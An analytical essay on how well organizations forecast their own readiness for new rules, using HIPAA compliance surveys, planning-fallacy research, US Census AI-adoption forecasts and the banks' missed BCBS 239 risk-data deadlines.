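# How accurately organizations forecast their own readiness to govern new technology

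## What a readiness forecast is and how to score one

A readiness forecast is an organization's statement that it will meet a specific requirement by a given date. Surveys collect these forecasts shortly before a new rule on technology takes effect, and later surveys, audits and measurements can show how many came true. In January 2005, for example, 74% of the US health care providers in one survey expected to comply with a federal rule on the security of electronic patient data by its April 20 deadline. In June, 43% of the providers in the survey's next round said they complied.

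The rule is part of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Phoenix Health Systems, a consulting firm, and the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS), an industry membership organization, conducted the survey together. The January figure comes from *HIPAA compliance still a distant goal as deadline looms* (2005) and the June figure from *HIPAA compliance efforts wilt in summer survey*, both articles on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

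Some providers surely misjudged themselves, but the 31-point gap doesn't show how many. The January and June percentages come from different sets of respondents, both are self-reported, and neither shows whether any particular provider that forecast success achieved it.

### Forecast, report and verification

Let F be the share of organizations that forecast, before the date, that they will be ready. Let S be the share that say, at or after the date, that they are ready (self-reported readiness). Let V be the share that someone else finds ready through an audit, a supervisor's assessment, a test or a direct measurement (verified readiness). The forecast error is F minus S, and the reporting error is S minus V. Their sum, F minus V, is the difference between forecast and verified readiness.

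In the health care example, F is 0.74 and S is 0.43. There is no V, because Phoenix and HIMSS gathered answers by e-mail invitation. Without V, we can't tell whether firms misjudged their readiness in both the forecast and the later report. If 80% of firms in an industry forecast readiness, 75% later report it, and auditors find it in only 30%, comparing F with S alone would put the forecast error at 5 percentage points. The actual error would be 50 points, because many firms overestimated their readiness both times.

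These requirements mostly concern governing a technology, which means having the people, records and controls to decide how an organization uses it and to check whether those decisions are followed. The HIPAA security rule, for example, required a named security officer, a risk analysis, audit controls (which record what happens in a computer system), regular review of that activity, and staff training. According to *Survey* (2005), a trade report on the January round, 93% of providers had named their officer, but only 32% had finished the training, 55% called audit controls difficult, and 18% said they already complied with the whole rule. Naming an officer is quick, and a provider that had done so could feel well under way.

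The same idea applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. AI agent governance is the set of inventories, permissions, monitoring, logs, approvals and lines of responsibility that an organization uses to control them.

### The realization ratio

What a reader of readiness forecasts wants to know is how often an organization that says "we will be ready" turns out to be ready. Two separate surveys cannot answer that exactly, but they do set a limit. Let A be the share of all organizations that are ready afterwards, whether S or V supplies the figure. Those organizations either forecast readiness or did not, so

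A = F × P(ready | forecast ready) + (1 − F) × P(ready | forecast not ready)

where P(ready | forecast ready) is the probability that an organization is ready, given that it forecast readiness. The second term cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves F × P(ready | forecast ready) ≤ A, and therefore

P(ready | forecast ready) ≤ A / F

The realization ratio, A/F, is the share of organizations ready at or after the date divided by the share that had forecast they would be. For the health care providers it is 0.43/0.74, or 0.58. At most 58% of the providers that forecast readiness reported being ready in June. If providers overstated their readiness, the true maximum was lower.

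The rate also has a lower bound. If every provider that expected to miss the deadline was in fact ready by June, those providers would account for 26 of the 43 percentage points. That would leave 17 for the providers that expected to meet the deadline, a rate of 0.17/0.74, or 23%. From these figures alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 58%.

Research on individuals suggests that the true rate is close to the ceiling. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, reviewed studies that sort people by whether they intended to act and whether they then acted, and found that the mismatch comes mainly from people who intend to act and do not. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013) pools ten studies that followed a total of 3,899 people over time, and its results can be used to check the formula. Of these people, 42% intended to exercise and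 did, 36% intended to and did not, 2% exercised without having intended to, and 21% neither intended to nor did. F is then 0.78 and A is 0.44, so the ceiling is 0.44/0.78, or 0.56. The true rate among those who intended to exercise was 0.42/0.78, or 0.54, only two points below the ceiling.

Organizations facing a legal deadline may behave somewhat differently. People who don't intend to exercise seldom do, but a hospital that expects to miss an April deadline may plan to be ready in May. The later researchers measure the outcome, the more of these latecomers A includes, and the further the ratio rises above the rate it is meant to cap. When A exceeds F, the ratio is above one and no longer limits the rate.

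All of this assumes that both surveys sample the same population. If they do not, A/F is a quotient of two unrelated numbers.

### How many honest forecasts should fail

A ratio well below one may be evidence of wishful thinking, but honest forecasters can produce one too, because a yes or a no carries so little information. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, the economist Charles Manski (1989) worked out how low their ratio can be. Suppose that each respondent knows the true chance of the event, given everything knowable at the time, and says yes whenever that chance is above one half. If the chance is 51% for everybody, everybody says yes and about half turn out wrong, so F is 1 and A is 0.51 even though nobody has made an error of judgment.

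Under Manski's assumptions, at least half of the yes answers should come true and at most half of the no answers should turn out to be wrong, so A must lie between F/2 and F/2 + 1/2. When F is 0.74, that range is 0.37 to 0.87. The health care figure of 0.43 is near the bottom of the range but still inside it, so the opening pair of numbers does not by itself prove that providers were biased.

A closer look makes bias more plausible. The 74% appears to include providers that were already ready and had nothing left to predict. *Survey* reports that in the June 2004 round, 18% of providers said they complied and 87% expected to comply by the deadline. These add up to more than 100%, so the groups must overlap. Suppose that the 18% who complied in January 2005 all counted themselves among the 74% and all stayed compliant. Then 56% of all providers forecast success with work still to do, and at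 most 25% of all providers finished that work by June. That is a success rate of at most 45%, below the half that honest best guesses should reach. But 25% is only three points short of the 28% needed to reach half, and with about 306 providers in the June round, sampling error alone could move the 43% by five or six points either way, so the result is only a hint of bias.

Manski's limit also requires that chance events affect respondents largely independently. When a software supplier delivers late, it delays all its customers at once, and many reasonable forecasts fail together. Something similar was happening in health care. According to AuntMinnie, Phoenix and HIMSS wrote in the January round that critical vendors had not supplied the software that providers and insurers needed for another HIPAA rule, on electronic transactions.

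Manski tested the limits on real surveys, with mixed results. Among women who said in 1970 that they intended to have more children, 66% had done so by 1975. Among those who said their next child would come within two years, 41% were right. The women's forecasts of whether they would have more children were consistent with the limits, but their forecasts of when were not. This is discouraging for readiness forecasts, because they always predict when an organization will be ready.

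As a remedy, Manski considered asking respondents for a probability. If they know their chances, the average of their stated probabilities equals the share that will be ready, so the forecast doesn't need upper and lower limits. A survey that asked "How likely are you to comply by April 20?" would distinguish a provider with a 51% chance from one with a 99% chance.

### What spoils the comparison

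The January round drew 318 providers and the June round about 306, and nothing indicates that they were the same providers. The two groups had a similar make-up. Hospitals with more than 400 beds fell from 25% to 22% of respondents, and practices of ten or fewer members rose from 17% to 19%. Shifts that small could hardly explain a 31-point gap. A bigger worry is that providers who answer an e-mail about compliance may differ from those who don't, and the published figures don't show whether they do. F can also vary with the sample. Finkelstein (2005) reported an American Medical Association survey in which about 35% of physician practices would miss the April deadline, which puts F at roughly 0.65. Dividing June's 43% by that figure would give a ratio of 0.66, but only the numerator would include hospitals.

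A realization ratio depends on the dates of the forecast and the outcome as much as on the samples, so it means little unless both dates are reported with it. The January 2005 forecast and the June 2005 outcome give a ratio of 0.58. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reported that 55% of providers said they complied in winter 2006, and using that later outcome raises the ratio to 0.74. Comparing the June 2005 outcome with the higher forecast from June 2004 lowers it to 0.49.

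The wording of a survey can also affect how many organizations report that they are compliant. In January 2005, 40% of institutions surveyed by the American Health Information Management Association said that they were fully compliant with HIPAA's privacy rule (Baker, 2005, *Study*). In the same month, 78% of providers told Phoenix and HIMSS that they were compliant with that rule. The samples differed, but the word "fully" probably accounts for a good part of the gap. On the security rule, three-fifths of the association's respondents rated themselves at least 85% compliant, while 18% of providers in the Phoenix and HIMSS survey called themselves compliant. Press reports of the same result also differ in wording. *HIPAA security rule progress still slow* (2005) describes June's 43% as "fully compliant", while AuntMinnie uses "compliant". Answers within a single survey can also reflect different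 standards. In the January Phoenix and HIMSS survey, 73% of providers claimed full compliance with the transactions rule, but only 49% were conducting all the transactions that it covered, in part because their trading partners could not receive them.

Requirements can also change. The deadline for that transactions rule was October 2003, but the federal agency in charge ran a contingency plan for organizations that were not ready and kept extending it. Only in 2005 did the agency announce that it would start returning non-compliant claims that October. A provider that had forecast readiness for 2003 and reached it in 2005 might count as two years late or as on time, depending on which date the scorer picks. The security deadline did not change, which is one reason it makes a cleaner example.

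Sponsors and respondents both had interests that could bias the results. Phoenix Health Systems and HIMSS (2005) announced the June round in a press release that also lists what Phoenix sells to hospitals, including data security and privacy services. A finding that hospitals lag behind the law is good for that business. That is a reason to look for a second source, though it is not evidence that anyone altered the results, and a sponsor cannot easily bias the *difference* between two rounds with the same questions. About 84% of respondents held an official compliance role and were in effect grading their own work, which favours a generous mark. But the sponsors had passed earlier findings to health department officials and members of Congress who had asked for them, so a respondent who hoped for leniency had a reason to sound unready. Respondents also had little to fear from admitting failure.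 Baker noted that officials had said enforcement would depend on complaints, and in June respondents named the absence of expected legal consequences among the main obstacles to compliance.

*Validity Concerns about Self-Reported Surveys on Rule Compliance* (2021), a handbook chapter, divides the distortions in such answers into misinformation, misunderstanding and misleading. A compliance officer may not know what happens on the wards, may take "compliant" to mean "mostly compliant", or may know the truth and report something else. All three increase the reporting error, and only some form of V can reveal them.

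### The inside view and the outside view

An inside view is a forecast built from the plan and details of the case at hand, such as the training schedule, the software contract and the weeks left. An outside view starts from how a set of comparable cases, called the reference class, turned out. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) drew this distinction in *Intuitive Prediction*, calling the two approaches "internal" and "external". They named the planning fallacy and attributed it to the internal approach. It is people's tendency to expect their own task to finish sooner than similar past tasks did, even when they know the past record.

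Most readiness forecasts are probably inside views, because surveys ask each organization about itself. Realization ratios from earlier deadlines supply the outside view, and using the spread of past outcomes to correct a new forecast is called reference class forecasting. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (2021) does something similar for business investment. It asks businesses how much they expect to invest, then later divides actual by expected spending. Forecasters can use the result, which the Bureau calls a realization ratio, to adjust the next set of expectations.

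Sometimes the correction raises the forecast. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Realisation Ratios in the Capital Expenditure Survey* (2013) reports that firms outside mining spent on average 30–40% more on machinery and equipment than their early estimates, perhaps because they had reported only the purchases they were sure of. The bank's economists compared five ways of adjusting the estimates, some of which took account of recent years or business conditions. Adjusting by the long-run average ratio of actual to estimated spending generally gave the most accurate forecasts. The Australian Bureau of Statistics warns that even a corrected forecast should be treated with caution where past ratios have varied widely, and the same applies to forecasts of readiness.

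## What research finds about forecasting one's own progress

Kahneman and Tversky published their account of the planning fallacy in 1979, calling people's neglect of past outcomes in similar cases "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction". The fallacy differs from ordinary optimism in that people can commit it even when they know how similar cases turned out. A company may know that it missed its earlier deadlines and still forecast that it will meet the next one.

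### Experiments with students

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross ran five experiments on how people predict when they will finish a task. For the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students finishing an honours thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada and asked when each would hand it in. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates, so the outcome did not depend on the students' own reports.

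On average, the students expected to finish in 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real average delay was longer. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, about a week less than the students actually took, though in a group this small the difference could be due to chance. Fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date.

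Later experiments covered smaller and more familiar tasks, such as essays, laboratory reports, cleaning an apartment and a one-hour computer tutorial.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | – |
| Academic project | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% | 74.1% |
| Non-academic task | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% | 69.9% |
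| School project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% | 83.5% |
| Computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | – |

An honest forecaster could miss some of these dates, because projects can run late by much more than they finish early, and someone who names the most likely date may then miss it more than half the time. But the students also stated how certain they were. For academic projects, their average certainty was 74%, but 37% finished on time. This weakens the case for Manski's remedy of asking for probabilities, which works only if respondents know their own odds.

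The students weren't just trying to look good, either. The researchers told some of them in advance that they would compare each prediction with the result, and those students were as optimistic as the rest. Still, thesis students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A readiness forecast might likewise show which organizations are ahead of others, even if nearly all are running late.

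The results for external deadlines make it harder to generalize from students to organizations. Of the 62 students whose academic project had a due date, 81% met it, although only 39% finished by the date they had predicted. On average, they expected to finish in 5.9 days, the work was due in 12.9, and they finished in 11.0. People who miss their own target can therefore still meet an external deadline. A readiness forecast usually names the external date, which should make it more reliable than a thesis student's guess. But a student can put off an essay and write it in the last two days, while a hospital that needs a year to replace its software can't make up for a late start that way.

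### Why past experience does not help

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. Of their thoughts, 71% were about plans for the project and its likely progress, and 3% were about possible obstacles. Only 7% were about the students' own past projects, mostly ones that had gone well.

One reason is that a prediction directs attention forward. Another is that past tasks seldom look similar enough to count. People also explain their failures in ways that make them irrelevant. When the students described an occasion on which they had finished late, they gave causes that raters judged more temporary and more specific to that one project than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness. A company can do the same with a missed deadline by blaming a supplier it no longer uses. (The students chose which episodes to describe,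 so they may have picked ones that really were unusual.)

Reminding people of their record is not enough to correct their forecasts. In the experiment with the computer tutorial, some students first reported that they usually finished such assignments about one day before the deadline. They then predicted that they would need 5.3 days, and took 6.3. Their predictions were hardly more accurate than those of students who had no reminder. Another group reported its record and then wrote a plausible story in which the tutorial was finished at the usual time. These students predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished by their predicted time.

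Even so, individual predictions in that group were no more accurate. They missed by about two days on average, as in the other groups, but were too early as often as too late. Similarly, a corrected readiness survey could easily give the right share of organizations that will be ready without identifying which ones.

Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, tested whether people who know they tend to run late allow for it. In two studies with 322 participants, people reported how many days before or after their own predictions they usually finished. On average they reported finishing slightly late, but this awareness did not make their predictions for a current project less optimistic. A company that admits it has missed deadlines before has therefore not necessarily adjusted its new forecast. A formal version of reference class forecasting did reduce the optimism in three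 of Friesdorf's four later studies.

Outsiders make the opposite mistake and expect the work to take too long. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 other students information about the people who had done the computer tutorial, including each one's own prediction, and asked when that person would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the people doing the tutorial had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the person's history, compared with 2% of the people themselves. But that history suggested a later finish, because the students completed the tutorial further ahead of its deadline than they said they usually did. Observers who saw only the person's plans were also too pessimistic, perhaps because they were judging whether a plan was believable and looked for what could go wrong. The observers' errors were no smaller than those of the people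 doing the tutorial, so a consultant's warning that an industry will miss its deadline may need correcting too.

### Bias, strategy or selection

The sponsor of a railway or a software project has more reason to deceive people than a student predicting when an essay will be finished, because a low estimate helps to win approval. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg is the best-known advocate of the view that such estimates are deliberately low. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, examined 258 transport projects and found that about nine in ten had cost more than forecast, and that forecasts had not improved over 70 years. They argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes in that time, and concluded that the forecasters were misrepresenting costs on purpose.

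Planners' failure to learn from past overruns is weaker evidence that they underestimate deliberately than it seems, because the students in Waterloo also failed to learn from their record and had no approval to win. Better evidence would be a gap between planners' confidential estimates and the ones they submit, or estimates that become realistic once planners have to pay for overruns.

Selection can produce optimistic plans even when every planner is honest and unbiased. Suppose a firm asks five suppliers how long a project will take, and their estimates scatter around the true duration with a standard deviation of 20%. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the shortest estimate will be about 23% too short on average, and a firm that always picks the fastest offer will nearly always see its projects overrun. If selection is the cause, overruns should grow with the number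 of competing offers and disappear where nobody chose among plans. A purely cognitive bias should appear with or without competition, and should shrink when planners connect their estimate to past results. The student experiments fit the pattern expected of a cognitive bias, so the bias can arise without strategy or selection, but they do not show how much of a large project's overrun it accounts for.

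Some projects hardly overrun at all. *Planning for the planning fallacy* (Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck, 2012), a Project Management Institute conference paper, analysed two datasets covering 4,000 public and private projects in the United States and the United Kingdom. In one dataset, practically every project went over budget. The other showed little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration, and the small delays were about the same for large projects as for small ones.

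Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues took this as evidence against a purely cognitive explanation. That seems right, but it does not show which of the other explanations is correct. The organizations in the better dataset may have had different incentives, learned to pad their estimates, or had more experienced managers, which the analysis linked to better results. Whatever the reason, an organization's own record is worth asking for, because the average for all organizations may not apply to it.

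All three causes could affect a readiness forecast, though probably not equally. Strategy should matter less in an anonymous survey than in a statement to a regulator or a customer, because a compliance officer gains little from making a false promise anonymously. Selection can affect the forecast earlier, when the organization chooses the supplier with the quickest schedule and then relies on that schedule to make its forecast.

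### Managers' forecasts about their own firms

Managers forecast some things about their firms quite well. The CFO Survey, which Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run every quarter, asks finance chiefs for year-ahead forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and unit costs. *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares these forecasts with the results the same companies later reported, using averages for 14 sectors in each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts were close to the results. The finance chiefs did miss the strong recovery in sales in 2021.

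Averages can hide individual firms' errors, because one firm's excess optimism cancels another's pessimism. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks executives for five possible outcomes for their own firm and the probability of each. Altig and colleagues (2022) found in *Surveying Business Uncertainty* that the growth executives expected strongly predicted their firms' actual growth. Executives who expressed more uncertainty also made larger forecast errors, which suggests that managers' stated probabilities are more informative than students' were.

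Managers are often far too sure of their forecasts. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) studied ten years of stock market forecasts by chief financial officers. Each forecast was a range that the officer thought had an 80% chance of containing the market's actual return. The actual return fell within the range 36% of the time. Those who set their ranges too narrowly for the market also tended to do so for their own firms' prospects.

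Sales should also be easier to forecast than readiness for a new rule. A firm forecasts its sales every year, measures them precisely and soon learns how far off it was, but it prepares for a particular new rule only once.

Forecasts about AI have less of a track record. In the CFO Survey's AI questions, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, 58.5% of firms had invested in AI in 2025 and 85.4% expected to do so in 2026. Part of this increase may come from the definitions, because a firm counted for 2025 if it answered yes to a question about investing, but for 2026 if it expected to spend anything above zero. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between experience and expectations among nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years,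 yet on average they predicted a 1.4% gain in productivity over the next three. They were not extrapolating from their own experience, but they may well be right, since the technology has improved a great deal.

### Questionnaires that score readiness

Instead of asking organizations for a forecast, researchers can measure the conditions for success. Researchers, mainly in health care, have written questionnaires on organizational readiness for change, which typically ask staff whether they are committed to a planned change and feel able to carry it out. To show that the scores predict success, researchers have to collect them before the change, follow the organizations, and compare the scores of those that succeeded with the scores of those that failed.

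Little research supports the questionnaires used to measure organizational readiness for change. In *Conceptualization and Measurement of Organizational Readiness for Change*, Weiner, Amick and Lee (2008) reviewed 106 articles and 43 instruments and found only limited evidence of reliability or validity for most of the publicly available instruments.

The student experiments give a further reason to doubt these questionnaires, many of which measure confidence. Among the students who thought aloud, certainty had no significant relation to whether they finished by the predicted time. Among those with essays and laboratory reports, the relation was real but weak (a correlation of 0.29). A high readiness score may therefore indicate that staff support a change, without indicating that they will complete it on time.

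### Six-month forecasts of AI use

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey avoids several of the problems in the health care surveys. Since September 2023, the Bureau has asked businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they think they will use it in the next six months, so the forecast and the later outcome come from the same survey, with nearly the same wording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the sample is 1.2 million businesses. The Bureau surveys 200,000 of them at a time, and about 20,000 respond.

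The share of businesses using AI grew from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares businesses' forecasts of their AI use with actual use six months later. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to the forecasts. The agency's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, puts the average error at less than 2 percentage points.

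For most of this period, only 4–10% of businesses used AI, and businesses expected that share to grow by only a few points within six months. An error of 2 points could be as large as the change they were trying to predict. The table therefore compares each forecast with the outcome in two ways.

| Forecast made | Expected to use AI within six months | Used AI six months later | Realization ratio | Share of expected growth that occurred |
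|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | over 25% more businesses than at the time | 14% more | at most 0.91 | at most 56% |
| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% | about 1.0 | about 100% |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 22% | 21.1% | 0.96 | about 80% |
| April 2026 | at most 23% | 24.6% | at least 1.07 | at least 150% |

The 2023 figures come from the news site TechInformed, and those for the start of 2025 come from Allen. The 22% forecast comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), and the April ceiling comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The 2026 outcomes are Census figures tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the May to July figure is an average of six surveys.

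The realization ratio stays near one throughout, mainly because most businesses that expect to use AI already do. The health care forecasts had the same weakness. Growth in use is a harder test. Unlike the thesis students, who were consistently optimistic, businesses forecast far too much growth in 2023 and clearly too little in 2026, as the technology improved.

The forecasts did signal that AI use would grow faster. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organization, found that the share of businesses expecting to use AI began to climb faster in August 2024, about six months before actual use did. Accuracy varied greatly between industries. Businesses in finance and professional services underestimated their growth in the six months to the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed.

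National totals cannot show how often individual businesses' forecasts come true. The Bureau sends the survey to each business in the sample every 12 weeks, so it could check by matching each forecast to the same business's answer 24 weeks later.

Changes in wording have made the survey's results harder to compare over time. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function, which almost doubled reported use. In 2025, under the narrower wording, 13.7% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, according to ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*. Because of the change, that forecast probably can't be checked against a comparable outcome. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S.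 Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The new term seems to have had little effect on reported use, which was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

How well a survey can forecast the use of a technology depends on what it asks. *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), reports that AI use among UK businesses rose from 9% in September 2023 to 23% in September 2025. The ONS's 2026 release of the same title reports that 13% of businesses in September 2025 planned to adopt some form of AI within three months, rising to 15% in December. If all of the 13% had been new users who kept to their plans, AI use would have grown nearly as much in three months as in the previous two years. More likely, many of them already used AI and planned to add another kind, so the answers can't serve as a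 forecast of how many businesses will use it.

Even in the better-designed American survey, a business counts as an AI user if one employee drafts a sales letter with a chatbot. Governing AI is harder, because it requires an inventory, permissions, logs and people who check them. Allen notes that 10–11% of respondents in the last four surveys of 2025 did not know whether their business used AI.

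## The largest banks and the 2016 deadline for risk data

The world's largest banks took longer than they forecast to organize the data about their own risks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, published principles for managing this data in January 2013 and gave the banks three years to meet them. The same 30 banks made the first forecasts and went through the later assessment, which avoids the sampling problem in the health care surveys. There are also three rounds of forecasts to compare, because the banks kept missing their dates.

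### What a bank had to be able to do

Risk data aggregation means adding up a bank's exposures from all its parts. To work out how much it would lose if a large customer went bankrupt, a bank has to find every loan, bond and derivative contract with that customer, in every subsidiary and country. This is slow when subsidiaries record the customer under different codes, or when staff copy figures from one system to another by hand. According to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), the financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that banks' computer systems and data were inadequate for managing risk across the whole organization. The Committee also expected better data to make it easier to wind up a failing bank.

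The 14 principles, known as BCBS 239 after their document number, include 11 for banks and three for supervisors. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) summarizes them. The first two call for strong governance of risk data and for IT that works in a crisis as well as in normal times, and a bank that fails these two will struggle with the rest. Under the four principles on aggregation, a bank should be able to produce accurate, complete and up-to-date risk data, mostly automatically, and to answer unexpected questions at short notice. The other five cover the reports that managers and directors receive.

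Each bank gets a rating from 1 to 4 on each of the 11 principles. A 1 means the bank has not implemented the principle, a 2 means it still needs to take significant action, a 3 means only minor work remains, and a 4 means it fully complies. A bank is fully compliant overall only if it gets a 4 on all 11. The January 2016 deadline applied to the banks that regulators had designated as globally systemically important in 2011 or 2012. All countries supported the principles, but some never wrote them into their rules.

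### Ready by January 2016

In 2013, 10 of the 30 banks expected to miss the deadline, mainly because of large IT projects, according to Markets Media's *G-SIBs Face 2016 Risk Deadline*. The other 20 expected to meet it. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2015) reports that 14 banks answering a second questionnaire in 2014 expected to miss the deadline, while 16 planned to meet it. Three banks had become more optimistic since 2013, so at least seven of the original 20 no longer expected to meet the deadline.

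The health care forecasts included providers that were already compliant, but no bank rated itself fully compliant (a 4) on IT or data accuracy. Fifteen banks rated themselves materially non-compliant (a 2) on accuracy, and 10 of them still expected to meet the deadline.

The banks' recent progress gave little reason for confidence. Their average rating over all 11 principles rose from 2.81 in 2013 to 2.85 in 2014. At that pace it would have reached 4 in about 35 years. The small increase understates the work they had done, since some banks lowered their ratings after they better understood how much the principles covered. But those banks also had reason to forecast a later finish, because the job was bigger than they had expected.

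All 20 banks that expected to meet the IT principle in time gave December 2015 or January 2016 as their date. If they had worked out the dates from their project plans, a few would presumably have expected to finish months earlier. It seems more likely that they started from the deadline and assumed the work would fit, which left no room for delay. They also had a motive to name the deadline whatever they believed, because the questionnaire went to their supervisors and giving a later date meant admitting failure.

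The Committee warned that the banks' dates might be "overly ambitious". Supervisors nevertheless found the banks' ratings of their *current* state generally credible, although the Committee had not asked supervisors to validate those ratings. The banks apparently assessed their current state roughly correctly but overestimated how fast they would progress.

In 2016, supervisors took over the rating from the banks. They found that one bank had fully complied by the deadline, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the "Principles for effective risk data aggregation"* (2017). The realization ratio for the 2014 forecast is therefore 1/16, or 0.06. The 14 banks that expected to miss the deadline were much more accurate, as at least 13 of them did miss it.

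Under Manski's assumptions, honest yes-or-no forecasters should be right at least half the time when they say yes, so about eight or more of the 16 banks should have succeeded. If each bank had an independent 50% chance of success, the probability of at most one succeeding would be about 1 in 4,000. The banks' chances were not fully independent, since they all needed the same kind of specialists and faced the same changes in regulation. Even so, this is far stronger evidence of bias than the health care figures.

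Part of the gap may be reporting error, because the banks made the forecasts and supervisors judged the outcome. In the 2022 assessment, supervisors noted that banks tended to view their own compliance more favourably than supervisors did. Some banks had considered themselves fully compliant for several rounds while still running multi-year programmes to repair their data. Most of these banks read the principles narrowly and saw their wider data problems as separate. Some of the 16 may also have believed in January 2016 that they had met the deadline.

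### Ready by 2018, then by 2021

The second set of dates came in March 2017. According to a summary by the rating agency Moody's in Digital Finance Analytics' *Basel Committee's Adverse Assessment of G-SIBs Risk-Reporting Practices Is Credit Negative*, one bank had complied and the Committee expected a second to have done so by the time the report came out. Another 24 would follow by the end of 2018, bringing the total to 26 of 30, and the other four would take longer. The Committee estimated that banks would generally need five to six years from January 2013, according to A-Team Insight's *BCBS Says Bank Compliance with Risk Aggregation Principles is Unsatisfactory*. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, quoted another warning from the Committee, this time about the "execution risk" of missing the new dates.

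These dates soon began to slip. In a press release on its next report, the Basel Committee (2018) said that most banks had made "at best, marginal progress" during 2017. Three were fully compliant at the end of that year, according to *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation*, an article on the news site Risk.net. But *BCBS 239 progress update*, by the software company Gresham, reported that the number expecting to finish after 2018 had risen from four to 13, with some finishing as late as 2021. The other 17 were still supposed to be ready by the end of 2018. Supervisors rated no bank fully compliant at that date, so the realization ratio is zero for both the original forecast and the revised one.

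The third set of dates comes from supervisors' 2019 assessment of 34 banks. Ten were to reach full compliance by the end of 2019, another 13 by the end of 2020 and six more by the end of 2021, for a total of 29. The other five were to take longer. In June 2022, supervisors found two of 31 banks fully compliant.

By then, four Chinese banks had dropped out of the sample and Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank had joined, but this makes little difference to the result. Of the 30 banks in both assessments, at least 25 were due to be ready by the end of 2021 and at most two were, a ratio of no more than 0.08.

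| Forecast made | Ready by | Forecast to be fully compliant | Found fully compliant | Realization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | January 2016 | 20 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.05 |
| 2014 | January 2016 | 16 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.06 |
| March 2017 | End of 2018 | 26 of 30 | 0 of 34 | 0 |
| June 2018 | End of 2018 | 17 of 30 | 0 of 34 | 0 |
| 2019 | End of 2021 | 29 of 34 | 2 of 31 (June 2022) | 0.08 |

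In 2014, 2017 and 2019, most of the banks were supposed to finish within about two years. A forecaster in 2019 would have been much more accurate ignoring the banks' plans and applying the one-sixteenth ratio from the first deadline. One-sixteenth of 29 is 1.8 banks, and supervisors later found that two had finished. In 2017, the same method would have predicted 1.6 banks by the end of 2018. The official forecast was 26, and none finished. The match in 2022 is partly luck because the numbers are so small, but almost any forecast based on the banks' record would have been closer than the official dates.

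### Whether the ratios are too harsh

Supervisors may have raised their standards between assessments. The three banks rated fully compliant in 2017 had all lost that status in the 2019 assessment. The Committee attributed this partly to the banks' own deeper analysis and the wider scope of their projects, and added that some supervisors had refined their expectations as they gained experience. In the 2022 round, it said that more intrusive inspections might explain some of the changes in ratings. PwC's *BCBS veröffentlicht 7. Fortschrittsbericht zur Umsetzung von BCBS 239* (2023), a note by the accounting firm's German branch, also lists higher supervisory expectations among the reasons some ratings fell.

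This objection has some merit, but the forecasts were still inaccurate. If the three banks had kept their top ratings, the ratio for the end of 2018 would be 3/26, or 0.12. Stricter marking may also have stopped other banks from reaching a 4. But nine banks were still at 2 on IT at the end of 2018, with significant work to do, and a slightly more generous supervisor would not have passed them. Some of the apparent tightening was also better measurement, since a bank whose data fail a surprise test probably had the same weakness the year before, when nobody tested it.

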